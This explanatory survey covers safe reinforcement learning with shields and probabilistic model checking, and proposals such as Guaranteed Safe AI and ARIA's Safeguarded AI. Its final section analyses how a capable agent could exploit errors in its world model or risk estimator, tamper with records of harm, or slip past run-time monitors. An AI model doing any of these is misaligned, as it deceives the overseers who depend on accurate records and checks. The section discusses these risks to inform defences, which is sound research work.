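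In AlwaysSafe, the agent knows the abstract safety model and has to learn everything else. In one test problem, the agent reaches a left state with probability 0.9 and a right state with probability 0.1. In both states, action a has a cost of 1 and action b has no cost. Action a earns a reward of 1 only in the left state, and action b only in the right state. The expected cost may be at most 0.1.

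The abstraction merges the two places because they have the same costs. A policy that does not distinguish them can take action a with probability 0.1, which earns 0.18 points on average. The best policy takes a with probability 1/9 on the left and never on the right, which earns 0.2 points. To find this policy, the agent has to know that the probability is 0.9. If it estimates 0.8 instead, it will take a with probability 0.125 on the left, and its expected cost of 0.1125 will exceed the bound.

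AlwaysSafe uses a more detailed policy only if it meets the bound under every transition model consistent with the data. Otherwise it uses the merged policy, which is safe whatever the unknown probabilities are. The optimal policy reaches the bound exactly, so the slightest uncertainty makes it fail. One version of the algorithm therefore computes detailed policies for tighter bounds until one meets the original bound.

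Simão and colleagues ran 100 repetitions on each of three tiny problems: one with 3 states, one with 6 states, and a 4-by-6 grid beside a cliff. AlwaysSafe kept the expected cost within the bound throughout, and the version with the lowered budget reached the optimal reward on the first two problems. On the cliff grid, a competing algorithm that made optimistic assumptions about the unknown probabilities violated the bound for hundreds of episodes. Every variable on that grid affects the cost, so AlwaysSafe received the complete transition model in advance, and the comparison provides little evidence about abstraction.

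### Continuous states and moving targets

A drone's position and velocity are six real numbers. Dividing the range of each into 10 intervals gives a million regions, and dividing it into 100 gives a trillion. Treating each region as one state also breaks the condition above, because two points in the same region usually have different transition probabilities.

Thom Badings and colleagues solved this second problem for linear systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021), each abstract action has a fixed target point, and the controller compensates for the exact starting point. The next state is then the target plus noise, wherever in the region the system started. The noise distribution is unknown, so the method uses samples to calculate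 an interval for the probability of landing in each region, which gives an interval MDP. The highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal safely in this MDP is, with a chosen confidence, a lower bound on the probability for the real system. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) extends the confidence statement from single transitions to the whole model and merges states with similar probabilities of success to reduce the model's size.

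Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid dividing the space. Their agent learns from runs of the system, using Hahn and colleagues' reward scheme, which ends a run with a small probability at each accepting step. In a simulation, a cart had to reach a target zone while staying on its track and keeping a pole within 12 degrees of upright. Direct learning found no policy in 24 hours. When they began with a much larger target zone and shrank it in two steps, learning took 44 minutes and gave a lower bound of 0.9526 on the highest achievable probability of success. The learned policy failed in 1.03% of 50,000 simulated runs.

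Both figures can only apply to runs of limited length. The simulated disturbance is normally distributed, so a push strong enough to topple the pole is possible at any time. Over an endless run, such a push will occur with probability 1, so the true probability of satisfying "always keep the pole upright" is 0.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce deadlines for visits to moving targets. They write the requirements in signal temporal logic, which describes real-valued quantities over time and gives each operator a time window. For a single target, their shield tracks the spare time

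b = τ − (d + vτ) / (u − w),

where τ is the time left, d the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed and w the strongest disturbance. Suppose a charger is 20 metres away and moves at up to 1 metre per second, and the robot has 10 seconds left, a top speed of 5 and a disturbance of at most 1. In the worst case it has to cover 30 metres at 4 metres per second, so b is 2.5 seconds. At each step, the shield makes the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps b from falling below 0.

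In the first simulation, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it met the requirement in 99.56% of episodes during training. In the second, it also had to find two randomly moving targets and stay with each for 10 steps, and the rate was 95.2%. Most failures were late arrivals, which the shield permits when the robot's speed limit leaves no other option. The theorem bounds the delay only in terms of how far the shield had to relax its condition. The method also assumes that the robot can change direction instantly, which a car cannot do.

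### Shields for an agent that cannot see its state

In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives observations that may not identify the current state. A full belief assigns a probability to every state the agent might be in, and there are infinitely many beliefs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tracks only the set of states that are possible given the history. This set is enough to decide whether the agent can avoid bad states with certainty, because the answer does not depend on how likely each possible state is.

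For example, suppose a robot in a dark corridor could be in cell 3 or cell 4, and cell 5 has a hole. The shield blocks a move to the right because the robot might be in cell 4. The robot can move left instead. If it then sees a mark visible only from cell 2, the set of possible states shrinks to that cell, and the shield allows it to move right again.

As with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, the engineer has to list every possible transition, but not the probabilities. The list may include transitions that cannot occur, unless the agent must also be able to reach a goal, in which case the list has to be exact. Even 20 states have more than a million non-empty subsets, so Carr and colleagues use a solver for logical constraints to find the safe sets. They computed each of their shields within a few minutes.

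The experiments tested the shields on six grid problems with several deep learning algorithms. The table gives the number of violations for one of these algorithms, REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
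| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also made learning faster on most of the problems. In a maze with traps, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. Telling the agent which states were possible, without blocking any actions, also sped up learning but did not prevent violations.

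Like the earlier shields that guarantee safety with certainty, these shields allow no risk of violation. Allowing a limited risk would require the probabilities that this method leaves out.

### Checking a neural policy after training

An engineer can also train a neural network without a shield and calculate its risk afterwards. COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this with Storm. Starting from the initial state, it queries the network for an action and adds every state that action can lead to, then repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Because the policy fixes the action in each state, the result is a Markov chain, which is easier to check than an MDP.

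The chain can also be much smaller. If a robot at a junction always turns right towards a nearby depot, the program doesn't have to include the roads on the left in the chain. Many randomised policies lose this saving because a network that assigns a probability to every action rarely assigns exactly 0, so the chain includes nearly everything the robot could reach under any policy. Gross and Spieker (2024) extended the checks to such policies in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. If the check is instead run on a version that always takes the most likely action, the result may not hold for the randomised original.

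*COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-bridge Network Maintenance* (2026) uses the COOL-MC tool to calculate that a trained maintenance policy has a 3.55% probability of a bridge failure. The tool measures this risk but doesn't reduce it, so if the owner required a probability of at most 3%, the engineer would have to change the training and check again. The check also doesn't limit failures during training.

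The calculation can also help explain a policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes removing one input at a time, such as a single measurement of the patient, and recalculating the probability of survival. A large change means the policy relies heavily on that input. The result is exact only for the model of the patient, and the paper warns that the policies may not transfer directly to real clinics.

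### Shielding with a learned model

Nobody can write down the states and transitions of a video game with images as input. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) proposed latent shielding, in which a neural network learns a compressed model of the environment and the shield uses that model to look ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) developed the idea further in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method doesn't have to be given a transition model, only labels that mark observed states as safe or unsafe.

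Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures in the learned model, each 15 steps long, and uses another network to estimate the danger up to step 30. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent may act. Otherwise a backup policy, which the agent also has to learn, takes over.

The aim is to keep the risk over the next 30 steps to at most 0.1, with a margin of ε = 0.09 for errors. According to the theorem, the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ if two conditions hold. First, in every state, the learned distribution over next states must be within ε/30 = 0.003 of the true one in total variation distance. Second, the number of simulated futures must be at least (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ). With 512 futures, the second condition gives a δ of about 0.25, so each check has a guaranteed confidence of only about 75%.

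The first condition is much harder to meet. Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for how much data is needed when the model is a simple table. With four actions, four possible next states and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 11.5 million samples of each action in a state. Their agents took only 10 million steps in a training run, and no comparable formula exists for the neural network they used.

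They tested the method on five Atari games, training each algorithm once per game. The table compares the shielded agent with the same agent without a shield and with a version that automatically adjusts a penalty for violations.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
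| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% without a noticeable loss of score. The higher scores are probably due to the choice of games, since avoiding hits also helps a player score. On Enduro, two standard algorithms without a safety mechanism committed fewer violations than the shielded agent. The shielded agents still committed more than 10,000 violations in every game. Some of these were unavoidable because the model, the backup policy and the estimates of danger all start untrained.

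### Trials outside simulation

All of these experiments used simulators, games or formal models, and trials on physical robots or in deployed systems appear rare. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* reports that Nikou and colleagues applied shielding in a real-world setting, but Pranger and Könighofer write that shielding has seen little use even in reinforcement learning research. Yüksel and colleagues point to a wider obstacle, that random exploration can damage a real robot or its surroundings.

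Physical trials cannot easily confirm a strict bound on the probability of failure. An engineer needs about 300 runs without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that this probability is below 0.01 per run, and about 30,000 flights to conclude that a drone hits a building on at most one flight in ten thousand. But even a short trial can reveal an event that the engineer left out of the model, such as a truck entering the car park.

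## Proposals to bound harm from general AI systems with a world model, 2024 to 2026

An AI system that answers any question, writes software or designs molecules can cause harm in far more ways than a robot on a road, whose possible failures an engineer can at least try to list. Several researchers have nevertheless proposed making such systems safe in the same way, with a model, a specification and a checked bound. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss serious failures and the system will meet situations the tests did not cover. They cite the method of Junges and colleagues as one existing algorithm with the kind of guarantee they want.

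### World model, specification and verifier

In their scheme, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then guarantees, in a form others can check, that the system meets the specification in the model. For the robot, the world model is the MDP, the specification is the bound on the probability of a crash, and the verifier is the model checker. They suggest PCTL as one possible specification language, and their formal definition allows the world model to return a set of distributions for each state and action, as a robust MDP does. The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs have to pass the verifier.

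Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
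| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks for some concepts; 5: AI-written parts that humans audit | 6: hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety; 7: everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–5: increasingly systematic testing | 6–7: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever; 8: the same, with a known coverage after finite time | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

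Probabilistic bounds like those described so far first appear at verifier Level 9. A shield that uses sound value iteration and a formula such as "never crash" has a Level 9 verifier and a Level 3 specification. Ordinary value iteration falls short of Level 9 because its stopping test is unsound. Good verifiers therefore already exist for small MDPs, where the hard parts of the proposal are the model and the specification.

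A Level 9 bound still applies only to the model. To correct for model error, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A long run therefore needs a very precise model, as with the earlier bound Tη on the error in the risk.

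### Bounding harm with many candidate models

The world model may also be a weighted collection of models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the probability of harm in this case. Each candidate model, called a theory, starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises or lowers that weight according to how well the theory explains them.

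Suppose the robot's engineer considers three theories about fast driving and gives each a prior weight of 1/3. The robot then drives fast ten times without a crash.

| Crash probability in the theory | Weight after ten drives |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.684 |
| 0.10 | 0.292 |
| 0.30 | 0.024 |

The weighted average of the crash probabilities is 0.05, which is far too low if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. With α = 0.1, the first two theories remain and the bound is 0.10. With α = 0.01, all three remain and the bound is 0.30.

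A smaller α gives more confidence in the bound. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the bound holds for every action. This is because the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. In the example, the confidence is about 70% for α = 0.1 and about 97% for α = 0.01. The theorem also holds when the data depend on the agent's earlier actions.

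For independent samples from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound using a simpler rule. The program picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and after enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least the true one. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. After ten drives the rule picks the second theory, which would be wrong if the true crash probability were 0.30.

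The main assumption is that the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior weight. If every candidate leaves out the weather, more data will not correct the error, just as more data did not correct the intervals estimated from dry-day driving. A longer list makes such an omission less likely but weakens the bound. With a million equally weighted theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00000005, so a single far-fetched theory can block an action. The calculation also requires exact weights, which nobody can compute for a realistic set of theories.

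Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated problem. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and its average reward depends on a hidden list of which features count. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so seeking high rewards increases the risk of an explosion. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a limit.

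Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost everything, which led to few explosions but little reward, while with α near 1 it blocked little and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. The theorem gives no guarantee in this experiment when α exceeds 1/1,024, so it probably did not cover the more useful settings. With large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of an explosion was 0.5.

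Like the δ-shield, this guardrail evaluates one action at a time. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1, and Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a risk of 0.1, have a 0.93 probability of causing at least one explosion. Bounding the risk over a whole episode would require something like a violation budget.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

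The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body, set out to build the scheme. Dalrymple was the first director of its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan included a platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates, machine-learning research to make AI systems use the platform, and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

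Rapid progress in AI changed the plan. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped the machine-learning part because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from that part to the tools. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

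ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The agency had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and it now considers that assumption false.

The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software, models and proofs that a computer can check. Specifications may still be probabilistic temporal-logic claims, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's published plans and updates do not describe a general AI system that already operates behind a gatekeeper with a bound on total harm.

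### Foundation world models

Under ARIA's plan, people and AI agents write the world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent build and check its own model while it learns. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments.

Its most concrete proposal is for an agent in an unfamiliar environment. A language model writes a specification and a PRISM program that describes the environment, and a model checker such as Storm checks the program against the specification. The language model uses any counterexample to revise the program. The agent then acts, collects new observations and repeats the process. For example, if a blocked corridor stopped a warehouse delivery robot, the language model would rewrite the program and the robot would plan another route.

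Storm can prove that the program satisfies the formula, but not that the program describes the warehouse accurately. Delgrange wants the agent to estimate the mismatch between program and warehouse continuously and to withdraw the guarantee where the model is unreliable. Some of the groundwork exists in earlier work that learned models with a measurable error, and in a 2026 paper that proved a form of safe policy improvement for deep reinforcement learning. However, Delgrange notes that current error estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. He also acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow and that errors may grow from round to round.

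### Can anyone model people and bodies?

Critics doubt that an adequate model can exist for the harms that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that proofs concern symbols, so what they establish about the world depends on how well the symbols match it. For instance, engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk. Dickson argues that if proofs about physical outcomes were practical, they would be so commercially valuable that examples would already exist.

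Biology is even harder to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also describes such models as far beyond the state of the art.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be incomplete if it is conservative. It can list everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and the verifier then checks the worst case. This works when the worst case is tolerable. For example, a car can stay safe around pedestrians with a model that assumes only a maximum running speed. But a chatbot's reader might do anything with an answer, so the worst case is harmful for almost every answer. The verifier must then block nearly every answer, or the engineer must assume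 that readers will not do certain things, which again requires a model of people.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But an agent can succeed by correcting its plan as it goes, without a model that covers everything in advance, and even a good model inside a neural network may be impossible for people to audit. They correctly reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. Writing the assumptions down helps others find mistakes but does not make the assumptions true.

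The advocates' definition explicitly allows an upper bound on the probability of failure, which weakens Dickson's criticism that they mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. His point that such bounds are estimates still applies whenever the model's probabilities come from data.

### Harms that are hard to define

A specification also needs a definition of harm. Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a formula about the photograph alone cannot identify the harm.

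The proponents' best answer is to choose narrower goals. A reader commented on Dickson's essay that he criticises the impossible goal of proving arbitrary DNA harmless, while Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could be valuable, and the proof would not require simulating a human body. However, a list of known pathogens does not cover new ones, and Dickson's objection does apply to another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires a bound on the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence.

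Another answer, suggested by Bengio and colleagues, is to keep several interpretations of "harm" and act on the most cautious plausible one. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation only if the right one is among those kept. The most cautious interpretation may also forbid so much that the system is useless. Bengio and colleagues say that translating ordinary language into such interpretations and controlling excessive caution are both open problems.

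### An agent that acts outside the model

Even a model that is accurate in ordinary use may fail once a capable agent searches it for high-reward actions. If the model is badly wrong about one plan in a thousand, an agent that picks plans at random will rarely choose that plan, but an agent that seeks the highest reward may choose it every time if the danger the model misses is also what makes the plan rewarding. In Delgrange's warehouse, for example, the robot might prefer a rarely used shortcut because its model contains no forklifts there. The correction (1 − ε)ⁿ is valid only if ε covers the situations the agent seeks out. The agent could also exploit errors in the program that estimates the risk, which Bengio and colleagues list as another open problem.

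The usual reply is run-time monitoring, in which a monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simple backup system when they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving the AI system for a limited time only. Monitoring is a good answer for a car that can pull over, if the monitor detects the problem early enough. It doesn't help much when the first mistake is irreversible, such as releasing a virus or stolen data.

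The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are correct, the theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, a cautious guardrail will probably keep both theories, and can then block the first attempt at tampering if the "harm has occurred" theory counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeds, the false records will count as evidence against the correct theory.

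Finally, a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson expects physical systems to need continuous inspection to rule out hidden changes and manufacturing defects. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but Ammann still lists the link between a proof and the actual system as an open challenge.

These objections are weakest for software, because the rules of a programming language are exact and correct behaviour can often be defined. Proofs about software still rely on assumptions about hardware and attackers. Dickson himself expects verified code to be worthwhile for AI systems that run infrastructure. He accepts that AI can help with proofs, and his main doubt is whether it will soon help model the physical world. ARIA has shifted its funding towards cybersecurity, where both sides expect results, which leaves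 the harder problem of modelling the physical world largely untested.
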